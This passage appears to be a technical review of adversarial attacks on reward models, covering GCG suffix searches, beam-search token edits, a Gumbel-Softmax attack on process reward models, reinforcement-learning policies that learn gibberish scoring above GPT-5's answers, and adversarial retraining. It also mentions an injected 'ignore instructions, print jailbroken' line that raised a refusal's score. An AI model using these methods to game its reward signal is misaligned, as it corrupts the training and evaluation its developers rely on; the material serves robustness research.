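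The record forces the search to leave a good string for a worse untried one, so it becomes more important to return the best string seen. A search over very short strings can also run out of new ones. At length two there are only 512 shortlisted swaps, so once any of them is on the record, the search can't fill a batch of 512 with untried strings. The attacker then needs a smaller batch or a longer shortlist.

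Faster-GCG also changes how the search draws from the shortlist. It favours tokens that rank higher, and it ranks them by the gradient plus a penalty for distance between embeddings:

$$\hat{g}_{v,i} = g_{v,i} + \lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_v - \mathbf{e}_i\rVert$$

The penalty discourages long steps, where the gradient is least reliable. Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with the true changes in loss over 640 samples, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The coefficient was 0.044 for the plain gradient and 0.285 with the penalty, a better but still weak agreement. These measurements come from attacks on chatbots and a later version of the paper than the one Christian and colleagues used.

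On a reward model, the penalty breaks the equivalence between the squared error and the raw score. Suppose token P has a raw gradient of −0.5 and lies 1.5 away from the current token, while token Q has a raw gradient of −0.3 and lies 1.0 away. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalised values are 0.25 for P and 0.20 for Q. Lower values rank higher, so Q comes first. If the score is 2 and the target is 10, the squared error multiplies both gradients by 16. The penalised values become −7.25 for P and −4.3 for Q, so P comes first. The choice of target therefore affects which tokens the search tries most often.

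### What the searches found

Christian and colleagues ran GCG only on GRM-Gemma2-2B. The short searches used the one-word prompt and two variants, one for the best thing and one for the worst. For the longer strings of roughly 10 to 20 tokens, they dropped the words "in one word".

| The prompt asks for | Length | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing, in one word | 1 token, exhaustive | 4.594 | −9.625 |
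| The greatest thing, in one word | 2–3 tokens, GCG | 9.445 | −12.586 |
| The best thing, in one word | 2–3 tokens, GCG | 8.297 | −12.383 |
| The worst thing, in one word | 2–3 tokens, GCG | 4.555 | −12.539 |
| The best thing | Longer, GCG | 9.680 | −16.969 |
| The worst thing | Longer, GCG | 7.672 | −15.961 |

The first two rows share a prompt, so their scores can be compared directly. Adding two tokens raised the best score from 4.594 to 9.445. The best longer string scored only 0.235 higher, but it used a different prompt, and the offset between the prompts means the true gain from extra length could be larger or smaller. The model may have been close to the highest score it can give, or the search may do worse when it has more positions to fill.

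The best short strings combine a positive word with formatting marks. The top one contains "LIFE" and a pair of asterisks, the mark for bold type in Markdown. Another is "** LOVE **", which scores 9.047. "LOVE" alone scores about 4.6, so the asterisks add about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with that gap predicts that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring score inflation, and it starts from "LOVE", which was already the best one-token response.

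"LIFE" on its own scores no more than 3.859, so the best single word isn't always in the best longer string. An attacker who fixed "LOVE" first and then searched for surrounding tokens could miss better combinations.

The high-scoring long strings contain emoji, bold marks and warm words in broken grammar. The highest-scoring one starts "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**" and ends by wishing a friend cheers. For the worst-thing prompt, one search produced a string that opens with a claim to a PhD and ends "This famous response WINS !", which reads like advertising aimed at a judge. Strings describing the question as subjective scored well on both the best-thing and worst-thing prompts, as did single tokens such as "depends".

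The low-scoring strings are mostly pieces of program code and markup that make no sense as answers. One search for a low score started from a list of the best single tokens, such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", and ended with code fragments that scored −16.25. Two of the four lowest-scoring long strings that Christian and colleagues print contain the start-of-text token. Some of the lowest-scoring short strings refer to sexual violence, and a word for Jewish people appears in low-scoring answers to both the greatest-thing and the worst-thing prompts. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training causes this, because names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected examples.

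### How little the scores say about inflation

The tables don't give scores for the starting strings, so the gain from each search is unknown. Most searches started from a row of x's or dashes. One started from a sensible answer, which said that there is no objectively best thing and that everyone has their own preferences, and GCG turned it into a garbled string that scored 9.336. The gain would be 3.3 points if the sensible answer scored 6, but 7.3 if it scored 2. One forward pass on that answer would give its score.

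The study also does not include GRM-Gemma2-2B's score for a well-written ordinary answer to the long prompts, so 9.68 could be far above that score or below it.

The prompts make it harder to call the high scores mistakes. Love is a good answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and such a question has no factually wrong answer. The stronger evidence of a fault is that asterisks raise the score so much and that ungrammatical text gets the highest scores.

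The sample is small as well. For each prompt, the tables list the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring strings, but not the number of searches they were picked from. The attacked model is the smallest of the ten and ranked lowest of them on the leaderboard, at 31st. The exhaustive search found that the models' highest-scoring tokens differ, which suggests that the strings wouldn't carry over unchanged to the other nine, but the study didn't test this. Christian and colleagues also warn that some printed strings may not match the token IDs that the search found, so copying one into the model may give a different score.

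### High-scoring strings as a way to interpret a reward model

Christian and colleagues see these strings as "superstimuli", by analogy with the synthetic images that researchers use to find out what a vision network responds to. An extreme string can reveal which features a reward model rewards and how reward models differ. The researchers didn't set out to measure an attack. They describe the GCG part as a proof of concept and say they didn't formally test their main hypotheses on longer strings.

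The single-token results support this reading better because they cover the whole vocabulary. More common words tended to score higher, on all ten models for the best-thing prompt and on seven for the worst-thing prompt. Positive words are also more common in English, which could explain some of this. After controlling for how positive a word is, the effect held on only two models for the best-thing prompt but on eight for the worst-thing prompt. Christian and colleagues suggest that tendencies of the underlying language model carry over into the reward model.

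They also had the ten models score about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to the website EloEverything had ranked through 1.8 million pairwise votes. On average, a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the human ranking, where chance would give 50%, and two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, while GRM-Llama3-8B chose "Sports bra", which the voters had placed 2,167th. The voters weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so some of the disagreement with the human ranking is expected.

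A long GCG string is harder to interpret than a single token because some of its tokens may matter a great deal while others may be leftovers that the search never replaced. Deleting tokens one at a time and rescoring the string would show which ones affect the score most, just as comparing "LOVE" with "** LOVE **" shows the effect of the asterisks. Christian and colleagues also point out that a language model trained with RLHF probably wouldn't write such ungrammatical text, partly because the training usually penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. They leave open how these quirks of a reward model affect the finished chatbot. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up on ten open reward models, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) pursue the idea that the quirks come from the underlying language model.

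## Experiments that edit or extend a bad response

Tamber and colleagues edited rejected responses until they outscored the chosen ones. *Reward Under Attack* adds tokens to flawed maths solutions without changing the solutions themselves.

### Editing until the rejected response wins

The main reward model in the experiments by Tamber and colleagues is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a new linear scalar head, trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They attacked all three rejected responses for each of their 100 filtered RewardBench 2 prompts, giving 300 attacks per method.

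Every method uses the same beam search. At each step the search holds up to 16 versions of the response, makes 16 edited variants of each, scores all 256 with the reward model and keeps the best 16. Up to eight of those 16 can come from the previous step, so the search never has to discard its best version, whereas plain GCG sometimes does. A full 512-step run scores about 131,000 candidates, roughly half as many as a standard GCG run.

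The methods differ only in how they propose edits. Besides HotFlip and masked-model swaps, Tamber and colleagues tried random edits that insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.

| Kind of edit | Success rate | Average steps, failures counted as 512 | Average steps, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple string edits | 93.3% | 97.9 | about 68 |
| HotFlip swaps | 95.3% | 93.8 | about 73 |
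| Masked-model swaps | 99.3% | 48.6 | about 45 |

The last column follows from the other two. For example, 14 of the 300 HotFlip attacks failed, and those 14 account for just over a quarter of the average of 93.8.

Random string edits use only the reward model's scores, yet they succeeded almost as often as HotFlip, with 6 fewer successes out of 300 attacks. With 256 exact scores per step, the search can find the few typos that help, so the quality of the proposals matters less than one might expect.

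Tamber and colleagues report success rates and step counts, but not margins or how much the edits raised scores. Their results therefore can't show whether a model looks robust because edits barely move its scores or because it puts a wide gap between good and bad responses. For example, an attack needs 60 steps to close a margin of 6 if each step gains 0.1, and about 60 to close a margin of 2 if each step gains 0.033.

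The same problem affects their comparison of model sizes. They attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had no adversarial training that they knew of. Average steps are in brackets:

| Model size | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

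The middle-sized model resists attack best, so robustness doesn't rise steadily with size. All three were harder to attack than the 3-billion-parameter model that Tamber and colleagues trained. Skywork's developers used 26 million preference pairs, far more than the public datasets contain. The extra data may have made the scores less sensitive to odd edits or widened the margins.

### What the edits do to the text

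In one printed example, the prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. The chosen response refuses, while the rejected response complies in eight steps. The attacks edit only the text from step 6 onwards. The rejected response outscored the refusal after 195 masked-model swaps, 371 HotFlip swaps or 4,295 simple edits. The last number is far above the main experiment's limit of 512, so this example can't have followed that limit.

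The HotFlip version ends in incoherent text. The masked-model version is partly readable and now ends with a warning that sharing such material is dangerous and that generating racist content is illegal. The response is still bad, because steps 1 to 5 explain how to build the generator. But the swaps moved its ending towards a refusal, which a reward model should score higher on this prompt, so part of the increase in score may be deserved.

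This may be one reason masked-model swaps need so few steps. Tamber and colleagues raise a similar point about a separate test, which checked whether a single edit raised the score. They note that many of the masked-model edits that raised it may have been sensible changes, and that some of the increases were probably too small to matter.

The synonym swaps that Bukharin and colleagues tested on reward models almost never succeeded, because their criterion also requires a stronger reward model to rate the attacked response as bad. They explain that small changes in meaning rarely make the two models disagree. In the beam search, a response can change by hundreds of swaps and only has to score higher than the chosen response. Running a stronger model over the 298 successful masked-model attacks would show how many of the edited responses are still bad.

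### Irrelevant sentences as a control

Tamber and colleagues also inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages into chosen responses, and counted any rise in score as a success for the attacker. They made 100 versions of each response with each of two methods. In the first, code put the sentence at the start, middle or end of the response. In the second, a language model worked it into the text.

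Adding irrelevant text raised the reward model's score in 2.33% of cases, compared with 31.2% for the study's retriever and 21.1% for its reranker, so the reward model was much better at treating irrelevant text as a flaw. This test is the study's closest match to a suffix attack because it adds text and keeps the original content. However, it doesn't search for text that raises the score, and it starts from good responses, whose scores have more room to fall than those of bad ones.

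A low rate for random sentences also doesn't rule out a successful search, because the control measures the effect of typical irrelevant text and an attacker looks for exceptions. If each sentence had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, an attacker who tried 100 sentences on one response would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one that worked. The true figure is probably lower, because some responses must be easier to improve than others. The best of the 100 might also raise the score by only a trivial amount.

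One of those exceptions is a line placed before a refusal. The line says that the writer is ignoring instructions, then gives a command to print a message about being jailbroken. The refusal scored higher with this line than without it.

### Training the reward model against the attacks

To harden a reward model, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. During training, they make one edit to each response in the batch and penalise the model if the edited version $\tilde{y}$ scores higher than the original $y$:

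$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x, \tilde{y}) - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

This is a squared hinge penalty. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If it lowers the score to 1.7, the penalty is zero, so the penalty never sets a target score for damaged text. A rise of 1.0 incurs four times the penalty of a rise of 0.5, so training concentrates on the edits with the largest gains. The weight $w$ sets how much the penalty matters compared with ranking the pairs correctly.

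Training applies the penalty only to single edits of ordinary responses, whereas the attack can make hundreds of edits in sequence. After 100 swaps, the text is garbled and unlike anything in the training data, and the next swap may again raise its score. The penalty would stop sequences of edits only if it kept every single edit from raising the score of any text, including garbled text.

They tried several kinds of training. Three use the hinge penalty, with simple edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted sentences. Embedding training nudges the token embeddings in the direction that makes the model's ranking worse, then trains on the nudged input as well. Paraphrase training pushes the scores of a response and its paraphrase together. The combined version uses everything except paraphrases. These are the results at medium strength, with average steps in brackets:

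| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| Embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
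| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

Combined training cut HotFlip's success rate by about 30 percentage points, and successful HotFlip attacks needed about 141 steps instead of 73. It hardly changed the success rate of masked-model swaps, although those attacks took longer. Training on inserted sentences also made the other attacks somewhat harder, which didn't happen with the retriever or the reranker.

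Stronger adversarial training helps more. At the highest weight for HotFlip training, HotFlip swaps succeeded on 42.0% of responses and simple edits on 30.3%, but masked-model swaps still succeeded on 89.7%. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences, fell only slightly, from 63.3% without adversarial training to 62.9% with the combined version and 62.8% with the strongest HotFlip training. Language models trained against the hardened reward models in RLHF also won slightly more head-to-head comparisons.

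The weak result for paraphrases seems to conflict with a finding by Wu and colleagues, who also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their model became more robust to other alterations it had never trained on. However, their test alters each input once in a fixed way and checks the ranking, whereas a beam search has hundreds of steps to find an unusual edit with a large effect. Even a fixed alteration can matter, since changing the answer format of maths problems could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A reward model can learn to score typical rewrites more consistently and still be vulnerable to many unusual edits.

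### Are gradient attacks the wrong focus?

Tamber and colleagues conclude that concentrating on attacks like HotFlip and GCG "can be misguided". Masked-model swaps often succeed against the reward model in fewer steps, and neither they nor simple edits need white-box access (the model's weights and gradients). The training results support this conclusion well. A developer who tested the combined model only with HotFlip would see the success rate fall from 95.3% to 64.7%, and might miss that an attacker without gradients still succeeds 97.0% of the time.

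Li, Wu and Liu (*AdvJudge-Zero*, 2025) add that a language model in training would never write the strings that gradient attacks produce, because those strings have perplexities in the millions or higher. They use short, fairly natural strings to attack language models that judge an answer by replying "Yes" or "No". Several judges were much more robust when the string followed a wrong solution than when it replaced the solution. The strings also affected a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5, raising the share of rejected responses that scored 4 or higher from 37.7% to 80.9%.

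White-box search suits developers who want to know how badly a reward model can fail. They have the weights, so there's no reason to limit a safety test to what outsiders can do. *Reward Under Attack* describes its gradient-based attack as establishing worst-case bounds.

Neither study establishes an upper bound, because any search, with or without gradients, shows only that the highest possible score is at least as high as the one it found. Masked-model swaps beat HotFlip, so HotFlip underestimated the worst case here. But this version of HotFlip had only 16 variants per beam and step, and it could replace only one token at a time. A developer could also rank the masked model's proposals by gradient, or run several attacks on every pair and count the pair as flipped if any of them works. Including gradients makes such a test stronger, but doesn't by itself make it a worst-case test.

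The comparison also applies only to edits inside a response, where a masked model has a sentence to complete and words on both sides. It has much less context for filling twenty empty positions after the end of an answer, so gradient search might do comparatively better there.

### Adding tokens to flawed solutions

*Reward Under Attack* begins with fixed edits to worked solutions, written by GPT-4o, to test how well two families of process reward models detect errors. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the average score by 0.78 on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but only 0.15 on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. Changing the numbers in the question and leaving the solution alone lowered the scores by 0.85 and 0.45, respectively. The results for pairing a solution with an unrelated question are hard to interpret. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch,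 with most drops near 0.8, and Qwen mostly misses it, but the summary table lists an average drop of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

For the adversarial part, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and searched for one string of tokens that raises their average score. They then added the same string to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the search had not used.

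#### The relaxation

GCG moves from one real token string to another. This attack works with blends of tokens and forces them to become real tokens by the end. At each position $i$, the attacker keeps one adjustable number $\ell_{i,v}$ for every vocabulary token $v$ and turns these numbers into proportions that add up to 1:

$$p_{i,v} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{i,v} + g_{i,v})}{\sum_u \exp(\ell_{i,u} + g_{i,u})}$$

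The $g_{i,v}$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, which make the search try different tokens instead of settling immediately. This is the Gumbel-Softmax method with temperature 1. The reward model receives the blended embedding $\sum_v p_{i,v}\,\mathbf{e}_v$ at position $i$. Because the proportions $p_{i,v}$ change smoothly, an ordinary gradient optimiser (Adam) can adjust every position at once.

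A blend of 60% "Thus" and 40% "Therefore" isn't a word, and no text can produce it. The attack therefore subtracts a penalty for blending from the average score. With $R_j$ for the score of solution $j$ with the string added, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j - \lambda\,\Omega, \qquad \Omega = -\sum_i \sum_v p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}.$$

$\Omega$ is the entropy summed over positions. A position contributes 0 if all its weight is on one token, 0.69 if the weight is split evenly between two tokens, and 11.9 if it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

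The weight $\lambda$ grows from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations. If each of 100 positions is split evenly between two tokens, the penalty is 0.007 at the first weight and 6.9 at the last. The score can't exceed 1, so the penalty barely discourages blending at the start but far outweighs any benefit from it by the end.

Unlike GCG, the relaxation never tests candidate strings exactly, so it depends entirely on the gradient. The rounded string can also score worse than the blend it came from if some positions are still mixed when the search ends. But the relaxation takes much less compute. Its 1,000 forward and backward passes on each of the eight solutions take about as much compute as 24,000 forward passes, while a GCG run with 500 steps and 512 candidates on the same solutions takes about 2 million forward passes.

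The researchers also ran the attack without the entropy penalty, using one unconstrained vector in place of a token. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, this vector raised the average score substantially, while a single real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. The reward model is much more vulnerable to arbitrary vectors than to real text, so an attack that never returns to real tokens can greatly overstate the danger.

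#### The results

The table shows average scores. The 2024 rows use the solutions that the attack trained on, and the 2025 rows show how well the strings transferred.

| Process reward model | Problems | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 2024 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| | 2025 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
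| Skywork, 7 billion | 2024 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| | 2025 | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2024 | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| | 2025 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

On the smallest model, adding 100 tokens raised the score of flawed solutions by 0.717. The optimised strings are mostly formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which add nothing to the mathematics. The rise would have been 0.84 if measured from the start of the search, because the attack began from a blend that scored 0.11, below the solutions' score without added tokens. The strings were almost as effective on the 2025 problems, which rules out the search having merely found a quirk of eight particular solutions.

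These scores can't go above 1, so the rise of 0.717, from 0.237 to 0.954, covers 94% of the available room. A stronger attack on this model could add at most 0.046, so we can't tell from this score how much stronger the tokens' effect could be. The Skywork models estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, so a score of 0.954 for a flawed solution is wrong even without comparing it to a good solution's score.

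*Reward Under Attack* describes the larger Skywork model as partly robust and suggests that scale offers some protection, but the results also suggest that the optimiser struggled on this model, which could explain the apparent robustness. One optimised token gave a lower score than no tokens, and 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50. An ideal search would probably not produce this pattern, because an attacker can always leave the solution unchanged and 100 positions allow far more strings than 50. GCG's exact checks might have found something better. Small differences, such as the rise from 0.320 to 0.389, also mean little with only one random seed in the listed settings and eight solutions per set.

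The choice of objective may have contributed. If a score is $p = \sigma(z)$, its slope with respect to $z$ is $p(1 - p)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.02 at a score of 0.02. Averaging the probabilities therefore gives a solution scored 0.02 about a thirteenth of the weight of one scored 0.5. Averaging the values of $z$ instead would weight all eight solutions equally.

On the Qwen model, the added tokens lowered the 2024 scores. The researchers attribute this to the rule that a solution's score is the minimum over its steps, because raising one step's score can push another's below it. The tokens' position probably matters too, since they come before the solution and so affect how the model scores every step. Even one token there cut the score from 0.658 to 0.355. This result shows only that one search failed at one position, not that the model resists such attacks.

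The researchers also perturbed the strings they found, to see whether each high score was an isolated spike or part of a wider high-scoring region. For the smallest Skywork model with 100 tokens, the volume under the score surface was 1.495 around the optimised string and 0.689 around random tokens. For Qwen it was 1.570 against 0.421, even though the attack had failed, so a large volume doesn't mean the attack works.

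### The missing suffix measurement

The most direct experiment would add a GCG suffix to an unchanged rejected response, score the response with and without the suffix using a Bradley-Terry reward model, and report the score increase next to the margin. No published study appears to have done all of this, and the closest ones each leave out part of it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a similar method in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They tested whether reward models give extremely high scores to rare texts, since a language model could then raise its average reward a great deal by writing such texts occasionally. They attacked Starling 7B-alpha, a scalar reward model, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant of GCG. The search could change all 133 input tokens, with no response to preserve and no chosen response to outscore.

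After 1,000 iterations, the best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. That is a modest gain for an unrestricted search, and the chatbot would almost never write the input, which has a log-probability of about −1,340. Kwa and colleagues note that a more powerful search might find higher scores. Theirs considered only 3 candidate tokens at each position, while Zou and colleagues used 256.

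Zhang and colleagues cut one set of their gibberish responses to different lengths and scored each part with the Skywork reward model on which GPT-5's answers average 17.48. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, and adding the final 256 tokens raised the average above 30. This rise of more than 23 points is larger than the model's gap between GPT-5's answers and random tokens. But the original text was already gibberish, and the trained attacker had written both parts together, so the same 256 tokens may not produce this jump after an ordinary wrong answer.

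The missing experiment wouldn't take much compute. A cached search of 500 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters takes about $10^{17}$ operations, so attacking 300 rejected responses would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$. A GPU that sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 28 hours. Tamber and colleagues needed roughly 24 hours on one GPU to run their HotFlip test on a single model.

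Each pair would need four scores. For example, the chosen response might score 6.0, the rejected one 3.5, the rejected one with a random suffix 3.1, and the rejected one with the optimised suffix 8.2. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses is then 2.5, and the optimised suffix inflates the rejected response's score by 4.7, almost twice the margin. The random suffix lowered the score by 0.4, so the extra length doesn't explain the rise. Tamber and colleagues have released their code and models, and the same script could record these scores for the untreated and hardened versions. This would also show whether their training made the scores harder to move or only widened the margins.

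## Attackers that work without gradients and what they show about training

In RLHF, the language model being trained, usually called the policy, is an attacker that receives only the reward model's scores for its own responses, never the gradient. If the policy can find the kind of text that gradient search finds, the reward model's weakness to such text can damage the chatbot that training produces.

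### Gibberish found by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues trained policies solely to fool a reward model. Their method, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), uses a fixed mapping to replace each token ID the policy writes with another before the reward model reads the text. If the mapping turns "dog" into "Concat", the reward model reads "Concat" wherever the policy wrote "dog". A fluent response becomes gibberish, and the policy learns from the score the gibberish receives.

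An ordinary language model almost always writes readable text, so its samples would rarely include gibberish for the training to reinforce. With the mapping, nearly every sample is gibberish from the first step. Zhang and colleagues also left out the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which RLHF normally uses to keep the policy's output probabilities close to those of its starting model.

The experiment used two mappings. The random permutation shuffles the vocabulary once and keeps that order throughout training. The identity mapping keeps the IDs unchanged but pairs a policy and a reward model with different tokenisers, so the same ID stands for different text. Each policy then wrote eight responses to each of 100 prompts. The last column below shows how far the attack scored above GPT-5's answers, divided by the gap between those answers and random tokens to remove differences in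 scale.

| Reward model | Text | Mean score | Responses above the GPT-5 answer | Lead as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | | |
| | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | |
| | Identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 0.77 |
| | Random permutation | 43.78 | 100% | 1.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 answers | 8.12 | | |
| | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% | |
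| | Identity mapping | 16.86 | 97.9% | 0.54 |
| | Random permutation | 14.81 | 92.9% | 0.42 |

On the Llama-based model, the permuted gibberish outscores GPT-5's answers by more than those answers outscore random tokens. The permutation attack on the Qwen-based model failed on 57 of 800 responses, and 48 of those failures came from six prompts on which it never succeeded.

The random-token scores show that these reward models don't score text highly just because it is strange. The permutation alone doesn't explain the high scores either. Before training, the permuted responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, although 9 of the 800 scored higher than the GPT-5 answer. Training raised the average by about 62 points without changing the mapping.

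For a prompt asking for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the permuted response repeats fragments such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule". It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. An identity-mapped response to a different prompt repeats the name of one of Llama 3's reserved tokens. If the tokeniser converts that name back into the reserved token, part of the score may come from a token that rarely appeared in training. The story example suggests that ordinary fragments are enough to get a high score.

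The high scores also depend on the whole response. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the identity-mapped responses, the shortest versions had negative average scores, and only the full 2,048-token responses beat GPT-5's average. Training rewarded only complete responses, so it gave the policy no incentive to make the earlier parts score well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward depends on sequence length, but the last 256 tokens might also contain something that scores highly at any length. Scoring those tokens alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

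### A policy rewarded for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues also train a policy by reinforcement learning, but they want responses that are demonstrably bad as well as high-scoring. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a stand-in for quality. If $r_1$ is the score from the model under attack, $r_2$ the score from the second model, and $T(x)$ the average $r_1$ of ordinary responses to the prompt, the policy's reward is

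$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x) \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is there to make any response below the threshold a bad choice. Bukharin and colleagues standardise both models' scores and try values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and a threshold of 0, four responses might earn these rewards:

| Response | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Reward |
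|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| The target loves it, the second model is neutral | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| The target slightly likes it, the second model hates it | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Both models dislike it | −0.5 | −2.0 | −25.5 |

The policy gets the most reward from a response that barely clears the threshold and that the second model scores very low. Adv-RM therefore measures how often an attacker can get an above-average score for a bad response, and its results don't show how high a score can go.

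The attack's success depends on both the threshold and the weight. In a test with two reward models trained on the same data in different orders, 92.9% of attacks on the training prompts met the strict criterion. This criterion requires an above-average standardised score on the target and a very low one on a stronger model. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut the success rate to 16.4%. Removing the threshold cut it to zero, presumably because the policy then settled on responses that both models score low.

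Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeds if the reward model prefers the adversarial response to another response but the judge prefers the other response. Four people annotated 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them. Two language models judged 128 prompts, and a preference counted only if it held in both orders of presentation. The "over-optimised" rows are for a comparison policy trained on the reward model in the ordinary way, but for three times as many steps as gave the best results. All figures are success rates in percent.

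| Reward model | Attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| | Over-optimised | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| | Over-optimised | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| | Over-optimised | 18 | 23 | 19 |

The judges disagree most on the 70-billion-parameter model, where the success rate ranges from 24% to 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too. The reward model and the Llama judge also belong to the same model family, so they may share some weaknesses. The human figures are the most trustworthy, but with 50 pairs they have standard errors of about 5 percentage points.

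The policy found a different weakness in each model. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion one to text without punctuation. Only the gibberish resembles GCG's output. A language model could easily produce the other two by accident during normal training.

Attacks transferred weakly to the 27-billion-parameter model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. The training objective partly explains this, because the attacks on the 27-billion and 340-billion models used the 70-billion model as the second reward model, and the policy learned to write responses that the second model scores low. The failure to transfer from the 70-billion model to the 340-billion one is more informative, because the second model in that attack was an unnamed in-house model rather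 than the 340-billion one.

### Retraining on the failures

Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each adversarial response with a better-than-average ordinary response and labeling the adversarial one as rejected. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrain the reward model from scratch, attack it, and repeat. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

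Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones, but the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. Most of the benefit is that training can run longer before the policy gets worse, which matters because developers can't always tell when to stop. The two rounds raised the total compute from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, and the results show resistance only to Adv-RM's own attack.

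Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for failures without gradients or reinforcement learning. To find bad responses that score too high, they start with a model trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad responses by default. At each position the model proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, and the search appends the token $v$ with the highest value of

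$$r(x, y_{<i} \oplus v) + \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far and $\pi$ the model's probability. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. A token that brings the score to 2.0 but has a log-probability of −6 gets 1.4, and a token that brings it to 1.6 with a log-probability of −1 gets 1.5, so the search takes the more natural token. Pathmanathan and Huang added the second term because optimising the reward alone can produce incoherent text, even when every candidate comes from the model's own shortlist.

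This search was clearly better than random edits and attribute-based rewriting at finding good responses that score too low. It did about as well as those simpler methods at finding bad responses that score too high, which are the failures an RLHF policy would exploit.

Pathmanathan and Huang then searched for failures on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, added the failures to the data and retrained. These pairs have wide margins, so every added failure had to overcome one. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report an average gain in robustness of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on 512 unaltered test pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other, or about 3 and 9 pairs. The robustness tests add padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings to the responses without searching for the worst case, so the gain is weak evidence of resistance to an optimiser.

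### What ordinary training exploits

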